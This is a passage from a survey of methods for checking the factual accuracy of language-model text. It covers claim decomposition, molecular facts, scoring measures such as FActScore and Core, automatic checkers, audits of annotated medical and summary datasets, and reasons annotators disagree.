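The statement that an athlete "was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be treated as one claim or split into three, about the medal, the event and the year. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 0% as one claim and 67% as three. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use this example in *Molecular Facts* to illustrate that researchers rarely define "atomic" rigorously.

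Wanner and colleagues base their definition of an atomic claim on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. An atomic claim states a property of one individual or a relation between two. An individual can be a person, a thing or an event. The claims don't have to be independent, so they can overlap.

Zhang and colleagues call the definition of an atomic claim contentious, and also start from Russell. They require an atomic claim to be indivisible, to keep enough information to avoid ambiguity, to be worth verifying, and to make sense without the surrounding text. The first and last requirements conflict. "She won a medal" is close to indivisible, but nobody can check it without knowing who "she" is. Adding her name, the event and the year makes the claim checkable but also divisible.

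There may also be no natural point at which to stop splitting. A checker could divide the date of Hitchcock's death into separate claims about the day, month and year, but few readers would care whether "Hitchcock died on the 29th of a month" is true on its own.

### Too little context or too much

Gunjal and Durrett describe a model's answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Even after a checker replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", the claim that she won an athletics medal could match a page about another Ann Jansson. The checker would then accept a false statement about the footballer.

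Too much context causes the opposite problem. If the claim also gave Jansson's date of birth and her club, it would identify the right person, but few pages about her career would confirm the date. A strict checker might therefore reject the claim because of a detail unrelated to the medal.

Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts" as a compromise. A molecular fact must identify the people and events without ambiguity while adding as little as possible. If M is the set of rewrites that remove the ambiguity, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite m, the best choice is

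m* = argmax<sub>m∈M</sub> |E(m)|,

the rewrite that the most documents support. "The Swedish footballer" is therefore better than her date of birth. In practice, the researchers don't count documents. They ask a language model whether it knows of several people with the same name and, if so, have it add a distinguishing detail such as a profession.

To see how often extra context does harm, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had a model write articles that deliberately left out one fact. For example, an article might confirm that an album came out in 2018 without mentioning that it was a compilation. It would then support the claim about the year, but not the claim that "the compilation album came out in 2018". After reviewing such cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett concluded that one rewriting method had overloaded 1.7% of the claims with context and another 9.6%.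 At these rates, a biography with 40 claims would contain about one to four overloaded claims.

An automatic checker can judge a claim using a document about the wrong person. One test of this risk used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. The checker compared each claim with documents about everyone of that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, relied on the right person's document.

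| Form of the claim | Correct verdicts overall | Unsupported claims correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bare atomic claim | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with the prompt from SAFE, an automatic fact-checker | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Context helped, but the checker still accepted most of the unsupported claims. Molecular facts exposed the most errors, although the simple prompt gave slightly better results overall. These biographies are especially difficult because most people in an ordinary report don't share a page title with someone else.

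Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, returned to the earlier biographies and varied how much context the automatic checker received.

| Claims checked | Context shown alongside | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claims | None | 33.0% |
| Bare claims | The original sentence | 41.5% |
| Claims rewritten after splitting | None | 46.0% |
| Sentences rewritten, then split | None | 44.6% |
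| Sentences rewritten, then split | The rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

The score nearly doubled without any change to the biographies. Many verdicts changed because the original claims used pronouns instead of names. The checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim when it named Susan Sarandon. Adding context also exposed some errors. The checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the claim once it named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

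The experiment had no human labels for these claims, so it can't show that 61.5% is closer to the truth than 33.0%. One of the paper's examples suggests that context can also make a checker too lenient. The checker rejected the true claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family, but accepted a version that wrongly called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, his brother-in-law.

### Errors in the links between facts

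Splitting can also hide an error completely. Suppose a source reports that a factory with 300 workers closed in March, that a hotel with 400 workers closed in May, and that the mayor resigned in June because of illness. Each statement below is false, but splitting it carelessly produces only true claims.

| Link | False statement | Claims after a careless split |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The mayor resigned because the factory closed. | The mayor resigned. The factory closed. |
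| Order | The hotel closed before the factory. | The hotel closed. The factory closed. |
| Comparison | The factory had more workers than the hotel. | The factory had workers. The hotel had workers. |

All three statements would score 100%. *VeriScore* gives an example of the same weakness, in which the claims about Chuck Norris left out the idea that a victory had "solidified" his reputation.

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) makes the assumption behind splitting explicit. It treats a sentence as equivalent to all of its smaller facts taken together, so the sentence is supported if each fact is. This holds only if the list of facts includes the links between them. The definition based on Russell allows for this, because a causal link is a relation between two events and can be a claim of its own. But a checker then has to keep "the factory's closure caused the resignation"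 as one claim, even if it looks divisible.

Eliav and colleagues examined splits of 40 sentences by hand and found that 5–10% left out some of the content, depending on the model and instructions. They did not separately count missing links between facts, so the figures don't show how often splitting hides false causes or comparisons. The risk matters for research reports because Huang and colleagues found that typical mistakes in them include reversed causes and wrongly merged facts.

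According to *QuanTemp* (2024), a test set of numerical claims, comparisons were among the hardest to verify because a checker has to find each quantity and then reason about them together.

### Trivial, invented and missing claims

A text can score well by repeating obvious truths. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test this weakness, they trained language models to write either uninformative or repetitive biographies. One was GPT-2, by then an old model, which knew little about most of the people.

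Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count. It gives each claim i a weight w<sub>i</sub> that is higher when the claim is harder to guess from generic statements such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". It then chooses the set of claims that maximizes

Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a selected claim and 0 for any other. No two selected claims may have one that implies the other, so repetitions drop out. Core also limits the share of claims that don't follow from the original sentence.

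| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies outscored the clean ones on the ordinary measure, but not when Core was used.

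Core makes it harder to inflate a score, but the score no longer measures only the share of statements that are true. An uninformative biography may contain few false statements and still score badly. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an editor looking for errors needs to know where the false claims are, regardless of how many obviously true ones surround them.

Fine splitting can also produce a lot of repetition. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze applied the filter to the biographies with an average of 43.5 claims each, only 24.0 remained on average. DecompScore, the measure in the earlier Wanner study, counts all the claims that the original sentence supports, so a method can raise its score by restating content as well as by finding more of it. This weakens the case for using DecompScore to rank methods.

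Splitting can also add claims that the text never made. When splitting a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List*, one method added that his recognition came after the film's release, and another added that the mid-1990s were "the years around 1995". If such a claim is false, it counts as an error by the model that wrote the text, even though the splitting introduced it. The earlier Wanner study recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With the prompt that split text most finely, this removed 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography.

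Discarding invented claims doesn't recover claims that were left out, so *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests coverage separately, by checking whether the claims include each verifiable element of a sentence. It introduces Claimify, a claim extraction method that also flags passages with several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which is right. Flagging these passages is useful to a human checker, who might otherwise confirm one reading without noticing another. The original text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims, and Claimify had the best coverage of the methods compared.

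### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting a claim can help because true details can cause a checker to miss a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, leading an automatic checker to accept the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in its error analysis, where compound claims that had not been split were accepted on partial evidence.

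The checker also needs a sensible rule for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways. One version takes the majority verdict, so a claim with two true parts and one false part would still pass, which recreates the original problem. The other avoids that problem by rejecting the whole claim if any part is refuted.

Splitting claims has both helped and hurt verification in experiments. In *QuanTemp*, it improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the different verdicts, by 31.6% on numerical claims. However, dividing claims too finely or too coarsely led to wrong verdicts. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical claims, found that splitting made results worse because some of the subquestions drew the model away from the central fact. That model already explored several lines of reasoning, so it had less to gain from subquestions.

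*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting text into claims barely changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied the cost by two to four. *Decomposition Dilemmas*, by Hu, Long and Wang, examines the trade-off in splitting, which Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze summarize as one between accuracy and noise.

Some of these differences are explained by how well the evidence matches each part of the split text. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. The gain almost disappeared when the checker received the same general evidence for every part. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by about 0.07.

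Eliav and colleagues added instructions one at a time to separate the effect of splitting text into claims from the effect of finding evidence. Eight language models judged whether sources supported AI-written statements, using 100 examples from each of three datasets.

| Instructions to the model | Fact verification | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the statement directly | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
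| Split it first | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| Also separate contradicted from unsupported claims | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| Also find evidence for each claim | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

Splitting alone barely helped on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other two. With all three instructions, accuracy was on average 2.3 percentage points higher than with none. The samples were small, but the result fits the other evidence that splitting works best when it leads the checker to look for evidence about each part. A person who relies on memory to check each claim may gain little from having the claims listed.

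The best size for a claim may also vary within a document. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly when sentences contain different numbers of facts, and proposes adjusting the split to each sentence. A short sentence with a single date may not need splitting, but one that lists a trial's participants, duration and results probably does.

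### Automatic checkers on research reports

Huang and colleagues tested several automatic fact-checkers on 621 sentences from deep research reports, including the planted errors from their experiment with specialists. SAFE and VeriScore split sentences into claims and compare each claim with snippets from Google search results. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own system, judges whole sentences after reading the full report and searching documents for relevant details. All the versions tested used GPT-4.1.

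| Checker | Accuracy | Precision for supported sentences | Recall of supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

Recall here is the share of supported sentences that a system recognized as supported, not the share of errors it found. SAFE and VeriScore wrongly rejected about 60% of the supported sentences. About three-fifths of all sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence unread would have been more accurate than using either system. The published figures imply that both caught roughly 80% of the unsupported sentences, but an editor who relied on either system would face many false alarms.

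Huang and colleagues attribute the low recall mainly to the search snippets. The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across several parts of a paper, and these systems tend to label the claim "unsupported" when they find no matching passage.

Splitting may have made this worse, because the researchers counted a sentence as supported only if the systems accepted all of its claims. If a system accepts each true claim 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true sentence with four claims only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of the time. That is close to SAFE's recall, but the calculation is only an illustration. The systems also searched differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the evidence. DeepFact-Eval may also have had an advantage, because specialists had used its verdicts and evidence when revising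 the answer key.

Huang and colleagues chose to label whole sentences to avoid errors from imperfect splitting and to keep the test usable with future checkers. The checker reads each sentence in the context of the full report, which helps it work out what pronouns refer to and preserves causes and comparisons. But a single unsupported detail makes the whole sentence unsupported. The sentence about the migraine trial would fail because of the twelve-week detail, and an editor would learn that the other four facts were correct only from the written reason that accompanies each verdict.

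## Annotation audits: errors that the first annotators missed

A claim-by-claim score is only as reliable as the labels it is based on, and many datasets keep the labels of each text's first annotator. In an annotation audit, researchers recheck labelled texts for errors that the first annotators missed.

### An audit of chatbot answers to medical questions

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) audited labels for 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They had told the chatbot to insert a factual error in 140 of the answers. They split each answer at its line breaks into about eight passages.

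Twenty people did the first round of annotation: eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They rated the accuracy of each answer as a whole from 1 to 3, then judged each passage and commented on any error. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer, while the medical experts could rely on what they already knew. The instructions stated that many passages, if not most, would be accurate.

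At least two people judged each of 1,741 passages that contained a claim. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, because nearly all the matching labels were "no error". Only six passages had an error reported by everyone who judged them.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 check the passages as an LLM judge (a language model asked to find or label errors). They used it to propose candidates, and left the decision to people. The passages that went to adjudication came from four sources:

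| Reason for adjudication | Passages |
|---|---|
| The first annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge reported an error | 389 |
| Nobody reported an error that the chatbot had instructions to insert | 35 |
| The annotators reported an error but the LLM judge did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Two new groups reviewed these passages. The first group, 21 medical experts, judged each passage from their own knowledge. They then read the comments that annotators or the LLM judge had made about it, and could report an error they had not noticed before. The second group, 156 fact-checkers, also read the comments but had to look for a trusted source that supported or refuted the passage.

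One passage stated that Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis can both lead to greasy stools. The LLM judge flagged this because ulcerative colitis is limited to the colon and so typically doesn't. The medical adjudicator had seen nothing wrong with the passage, but after reading the judge's comment called the claim a major error, because the body absorbs nutrients much higher in the gut.

### How many errors the first annotators caught

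Cecil and Freedman compared the first annotators' labels with the medical adjudicators' verdicts. In 70% of comparisons, the adjudicator saw an error where the annotator had seen none. The reverse happened in only 3%. When they compared the labels with the fact-checkers' verdicts, the figures were 64% and 5%.

The 70% covers only the 834 disputed passages, about half of which were included because no annotator had flagged them, so it is not a miss rate. To measure recall, Cecil and Freedman added back the passages on which all the annotators and the LLM judge had agreed.

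| Who looked for errors | Recall, by medical adjudicators' verdicts | Recall, by fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 23% |
| Medical experts on the first pass | 12% | 11% |
| All first annotators | 21% | 20% |
| LLM judge | 71% | 80% |

The annotators raised few false alarms. By the medical adjudicators' verdicts, 87% of their flags marked real errors.

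The medical experts caught the fewest errors. They were the only group that did not have to look anything up, and Cantor and Marsh's experiments suggest that experts sometimes accept a statement because it seems about right. But each group judged different passages, which Cecil and Freedman did not assign at random, so the ranking may partly reflect which passages each group saw.

Many of the missed errors were serious. Before reading any comments, the medical adjudicators found a major error in 35% of their judgments and a minor error in another 30%. A major error was one that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

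Both these annotators and the PhD students who checked research reports had to give a verdict on every item, yet the PhD students caught at least half of the planted errors. One possible reason is that these annotators judged whole passages, which can contain several claims, and could give a verdict without considering each claim. The PhD students checked individual sentences. They also worked on reports in their own specialty and knew that some of the sentences were hidden tests.

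### How far to trust the miss rates

The audit makes the annotators look better than they were, because nobody adjudicated the passages that all the annotators and the LLM judge had accepted, so any errors there don't count as misses. Everyone overlooked an inserted error in 35 passages, which suggests that they overlooked other errors too. The LLM judge also missed many errors that people had found. It flagged 592 of the 834 disputed passages, and the medical adjudicators upheld about 90% of those flags. But they also found errors in 173 of the 242 passages it had not flagged.

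Other features of the audit make the annotators look worse. The adjudicators knew that some reviewers had noticed problems with each passage, which may have made them suspicious. After reading the reviewers' comments, medical adjudicators changed "no error" to an error in about 8% of all their judgments, and "needs research" to an error in another 12%. Some of those comments, like the one about ulcerative colitis, pointed out a real mistake, but a persuasive comment could also be wrong. Cecil and Freedman did not include passages that everyone had accepted, so we can't tell from the audit how often the adjudicators would have marked a correct passage as wrong.

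The two stages also defined errors differently. The first annotators did not have to verify references, whereas the medical adjudicators were instructed to count a citation to a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Of the passages that the medical adjudicators judged faulty, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Some of these passages also contained other errors, but some of the "misses" were probably errors that the first annotators had not been asked to find.

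The adjudicators also disagreed at times. Two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the 114 passages that both reviewed, with an alpha of 0.05, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 passages. A fact-checker and a medical expert disagreed about one answer's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and called it a fabrication, while the medical expert accepted it as a possible complication.

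The first annotators' labels allow a rough check that involves neither the LLM judge nor the adjudicators. By the reasoning behind Pólya's rule for proofreaders, the share of one reader's flags that a second reader repeats is a rough estimate of the second reader's recall. With each passage weighted equally, two annotators both reported an error in 28.9 passages and only one did in 215.7. (The numbers are fractional because some passages had many pairs of annotators.) The second reader's recall is therefore

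2 × 28.9 / (2 × 28.9 + 215.7) ≈ 21%.

This estimate matches the audited figure. The match is partly luck, because false alarms and easy errors distort the estimate in opposite directions. Still, the match makes it unlikely that the low recall comes only from an LLM judge that flags too many errors or from adjudicators who accepted its incorrect flags.

### Accurate answers with faulty passages

Cecil and Freedman also compared the annotators' ratings of whole answers with the share of passages in each answer marked as faulty in the audited labels. Answers with a larger share of faulty passages tended to get lower ratings, but the relationship was loose (correlation of −0.39).

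Most answers that had at least three passages and the highest possible average rating contained at least one faulty passage, and in several of them more than half the passages were faulty. When an answer had only one or two passages and all were faulty, the most common rating was "fully accurate". Annotators who considered an error too small to matter could have chosen the middle rating, "mostly accurate, but includes some errors", so the top rating suggests that they didn't notice the error or didn't regard it as one.

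An editor or doctor who approves a whole draft makes a similar overall judgment. This result fits the experiment in which most physicians left serious errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and later called the drafts trustworthy.

### Going back over an existing medical dataset

To find out whether other datasets had the same problem, Cecil and Freedman applied their method to MedExpert, which contains chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They sent medical adjudicators 124 passages on which the LLM judge disagreed with the published labels.

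| Who had reported an error | Passages | Upheld by the adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Only the LLM judge | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| Only the original annotators | 59 | 32 (54%) |

The original annotators had therefore missed errors, and also flagged some passages that the adjudicators considered correct. For example, one annotator objected that an ultrasound scan can't detect every abnormality, but the chatbot hadn't claimed that it could.

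One answer said that bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus. The adjudicator called this a major error. Another passage said the patient's feet are placed in stirrups for the procedure, which is wrong but poses little danger. MedExpert's annotators were mainly looking for errors that could harm patients, so they may have noticed this one and ignored it. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they did not audit MedExpert by its own rules. Their result also doesn't measure the overall miss rate, because they chose only disputed passages.

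### Summaries and answers based on source documents

Annotators who compare a text with a source need less outside knowledge because they have the evidence at hand. They still miss errors, according to Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. The researchers re-examined part of DeFacto, a collection of news summaries in which people had explained what was inconsistent with the article. Their sample contained 1,150 summaries that the original annotators had labelled inconsistent and 500 that they had labelled consistent.

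The researchers first rewrote the explanations so that each described a single error. They could use only about a quarter of them unchanged, because some merged several errors and others were vague, incomplete or wrong. They suspected that another round of human reading alone would uncover few of the missing errors, so they asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, accepting that many would be false alarms, and screened the suggestions themselves.

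The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the first annotators had missed roughly a quarter of the errors now known. Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors.

Two people independently screened the suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Agreement was far higher than in the medical audit, but the task was easier because they judged specific suggestions instead of searching for errors. The high kappa shows that they could recognize errors among the suggestions, but it doesn't show whether the suggestions included every error.

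The researchers dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. In one case, the article said "the time came" for an astronaut's departure from the International Space Station, and the summary said he had left. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which also uses language models to find doubtful labels for people to review, keeps such cases in a separate "ambiguous" category. Dropping them makes a dataset cleaner, but also easier than real editing, because an editor has to decide what to do with them.

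An audit that relies on GPT-4o to suggest errors probably also misses many details that are true but absent from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed in later tests, and 102 were details of this kind, such as the correct name of an asteroid. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88% of the false ones. It seems to overlook unsupported statements when they match facts it learned in training.

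The increase was larger for RAGTruth, a widely used set of AI answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied documents or data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that an earlier project relabelled 408 RAGTruth texts and raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. They audited the full test set of 2,675 texts themselves. A language model's judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 texts, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. They also inspected 70 of the texts where the judgments and labels matched, and found more than 98% of those labels correct.

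The new labels contain 3.1 times as many marked errors as the old ones and 1.68 times as many faulty texts. The increase in faulty texts is a better measure of what people missed, because one auditor may mark a long phrase as a single error and another may divide it into three. If all the original flags were right, the first annotators had missed about 40% of the faulty texts. They had marked no errors in 676 texts.

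Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new errors by type:

| Type of error | Share of new errors |
|---|---|
| Generalization that the source does not support | 39% |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25% |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% |
| Outside knowledge that replaces what the source says | 8% |
| Other | 10% |

Many of the missed errors are easy to overlook. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the AI text gave the figures as "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source gave a plaintiff's name as Joe Doe, but the AI text had John Doe.

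Part of the increase may come from a stricter standard. Yu and colleagues judged only faithfulness, so they counted added information that was not in the source as an error even if it was true. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, LLM judges checked short answers to general-knowledge questions that people had labelled for factuality. Most of the judges agreed better with those labels when told to test for factuality instead of faithfulness. The choice of standard could therefore give two audits different totals even if the first annotators had overlooked nothing.

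### Correct texts that annotators flagged

An audit that looks only for missed errors can only raise the error count. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) also looked for consistent texts that had been wrongly labelled inconsistent. They used four datasets that label whether one text is consistent with another, and had several language models relabel 160 examples from each. Whenever the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

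The auditors found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotator had marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

Another dataset consisted of the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied in 2020, and 17% of its labels were wrong. The original annotators had labelled only about 11% of the summaries consistent, so missed errors could account for at most about 11 of those 17 percentage points. At least a third of the wrong labels must therefore have been false alarms. Missed errors evidently didn't outnumber false alarms by as much in this dataset as they did in the medical answers.

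### How missing labels distort benchmarks

Researchers use datasets like these as benchmarks for error-detection software. If the labels omit a real error, the benchmark counts a correct detection of it as a false alarm and does not penalize a detector that misses it.

Suppose a set of passages contains 100 errors and the annotators labelled 21 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 100 and score 21% precision against their labels. A detector that flagged only the 21 labelled errors would score 100% on both precision and recall, despite missing the other 79.

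The effect can be large. Cecil and Freedman first tested their LLM judge only on passages where all the annotators had agreed, which left six labelled errors. The judge found five of them, but its precision was 2%. With the adjudicated labels, its precision was 90%.

Both figures are extreme. The first set of labels excluded every passage on which the annotators disagreed, which removed most of the errors people had found. The second favored the LLM judge, because the passages shown to the adjudicators were selected based on its own flags. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 another nine times with the same instructions, its median precision by the medical adjudicators' verdicts fell to 82% and its recall from 71% to 67%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83% precision and 59% recall. Some of the new "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody had adjudicated, so even an audited benchmark can put a new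 detector at a disadvantage.

Wrong labels can also change which system appears best. After Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, and DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth. The researchers had trained DeBERTa-v3 on examples from the same datasets, so it may have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Adding annotators helps only if researchers combine the labels sensibly. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a majority vote on each sentence, although its authors also audited the annotators' work and gave them feedback. A vote removes one person's false alarms, but it also removes real errors that only one person noticed. If three people each catch 21% of errors independently, at least two of them will catch the same error only 11% of the time, so the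 vote finds fewer errors than one person working alone. At least one of the three will catch it 51% of the time. Sending every flag to an adjudicator would preserve more than four times as many real errors as the vote, but would require reviewing many more passages.

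## Disagreement between annotators

A majority vote discards the minority's label, which makes sense only if the minority was wrong. Competent people can label the same passage differently for at least six reasons, only some of which are mistakes. In the table below, the ultrasound example comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the drinking-age example comes from *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), and the example about people leaving a trial is invented. The rest come from *FaithBench*, in which specialists labelled AI summaries of short passages.

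| Reason | Source | Text to check | Why the labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person overlooked the error | Goldfish weigh 1 pound. Koi weigh up to 2 pounds and grow to 2 meters. | Koi weigh 1 pound and grow to 2 meters. | The length is right, so one person doesn't notice that the weight is the goldfish's. |
| One person misread the source | "Hourglass" is a song by Disclosure. *Hourglass* is an album by James Taylor. | The song is on Taylor's album. | One person connects the two facts, as the language model did. |
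| The claim is ambiguous | Drinking laws in several countries | The legal drinking age is 18. | One person thinks of the UK, the other of the US. |
| The evidence is mixed | A trial report has four people leaving in its summary and five in a table. | Four people left the trial. | Each person relies on a different page. |
| They draw the boundary differently | The best ultrasound pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. | Go "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". | One person marks the whole phrase, the other only the numbers. |
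| They set different thresholds | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. | Only one person accepts the rounding. |

In the first two cases, one annotator is wrong and will probably admit it when a colleague points to the relevant line, but in the other four, both annotators can defend their labels.

Ambiguous claims and mixed evidence are common in practice. Thorne and colleagues turned questions from search engine users into claims and had crowdworkers check each claim against sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it, often because the answer depended on the place or time. Evidence was also mixed within individual sections. Of the sections that supported a claim, 11% also contained sentences refuting it, and of those that refuted a claim, 23% also contained sentences supporting it.

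Most disagreements in this dataset, later named AmbiFC, were about whether the evidence was sufficient. About five in six were between "neutral" and one of the other two verdicts, and the rest were between "supported" and "refuted". *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, a 2023 paper on ambiguous sentences, reports a similar pattern. Its four validators agreed less about "neutral" (0.44) than about contradiction (0.62) or entailment (0.65) on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators.

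Some of these splits probably arose from oversights rather than different thresholds, because a worker who overlooks the decisive sentence will also answer "neutral". Thorne and colleagues' workers agreed more about the introductions of articles (0.52) than about later sections, where relevant sentences were rarer.

Specialists' thresholds can also seem inconsistent. In FaithBench, two summaries each added a detail that a reader could infer from the context, but the additions have different labels. One source gave the number of confirmed "cases" in China and other countries in February 2020, and the summary called them cases of "the disease". The published label is "unwanted", meaning a clear and unwelcome error. The other summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although its source mentioned only the directors and the screenplay. That addition is labelled "benign", meaning a departure from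 the source that readers would accept.

### How the design of a task affects agreement

Agreement scores depend on how many of these decisions the researchers leave to the annotators. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), an error-detection competition, had people check answers from 17 language models. *LongNovel* (2026) used summaries of long stretches of novels. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbot answers that set out both sides of a dispute.

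| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Two people compared answers with verified answers and evidence | Cohen's kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| *LongNovel* | Two researchers compared a faulty summary with a sound one | Cohen's kappa 0.82–1.00, depending on the type of error |
| *RAGTruth* | Two people marked errors in short texts, with the source alongside | 91.8% for whole texts, 78.8% for marked phrases |
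| Chang and colleagues | Five people per answer looked for arguments added or left out | Alpha 0.60 for additions, 0.73 for omissions |
| *FaithBench* | Specialists marked errors in difficult summaries, then discussed them | Alpha 0.75 for clear cases, 0.58 with borderline labels |
| Thorne and colleagues | Crowdworkers judged whether Wikipedia sections supported a claim | Fleiss' kappa 0.36 |

The scores are not directly comparable, because RAGTruth's are raw percentages. Its 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83, since 43% of its texts contained a marked error and two people flagging texts at that rate at random would agree about 51% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, 92% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.16.

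Niu and colleagues made agreement easier by choosing questions about daily life with three source passages each, hiring annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields, and setting rules for borderline cases. A true detail counted as an error if it was missing from the source. So did a statement that a restaurant lacked some feature when its record left that field empty. Extra tags on these cases let later users apply a different rule.

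Annotators agreed less on which phrases to mark, partly because two people can notice the same error but mark different words. They can also notice different errors in the same text, and so agree that it is faulty but not why.

Chang and colleagues avoided many questions about boundaries by counting only whole arguments that an answer had added or dropped. They put slighter changes, such as "unanimity" for "consensus", in a separate "ambiguous" group. Although omissions are usually harder to notice, their annotators agreed more about omissions than about additions, probably because each answer came with a list of two to six arguments that they could tick off. To identify an addition, they had to decide whether an elaboration amounted to a new argument. They made 1,370 judgments in 25 paid hours, or about one a minute.

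The LongNovel researchers reached high agreement on much longer sources, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. They had no time limit and could look for differences between a faulty summary and a sound one shown beside it. If they knew that only one was faulty, they could pick the worse one without needing a threshold. About half of the faulty summaries in the test set also contained errors deliberately inserted using a language model. Agreement was perfect for wrong numbers and lowest, at 0.82, for events in the wrong order. An editor has no sound version to compare with the draft. Neither did the readers who checked individual claims about novels for FABLES, and their kappa was 0.62.

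FaithBench kept only passages whose summaries had often caused automatic detectors to disagree, which also lowered agreement among its specialist annotators. When they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their labels, although they were encouraged to keep any label they were confident about.

### False alarms in hotel summaries

Disagreement can also come from people who flag correct text. The clearest evidence is in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of "highlights", short AI-written texts about a hotel's attractions. The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers online to compare 496 highlights with the hotels' own descriptions and mark any phrase that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against those descriptions. Each person checked eight highlights, and two people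 checked each highlight.

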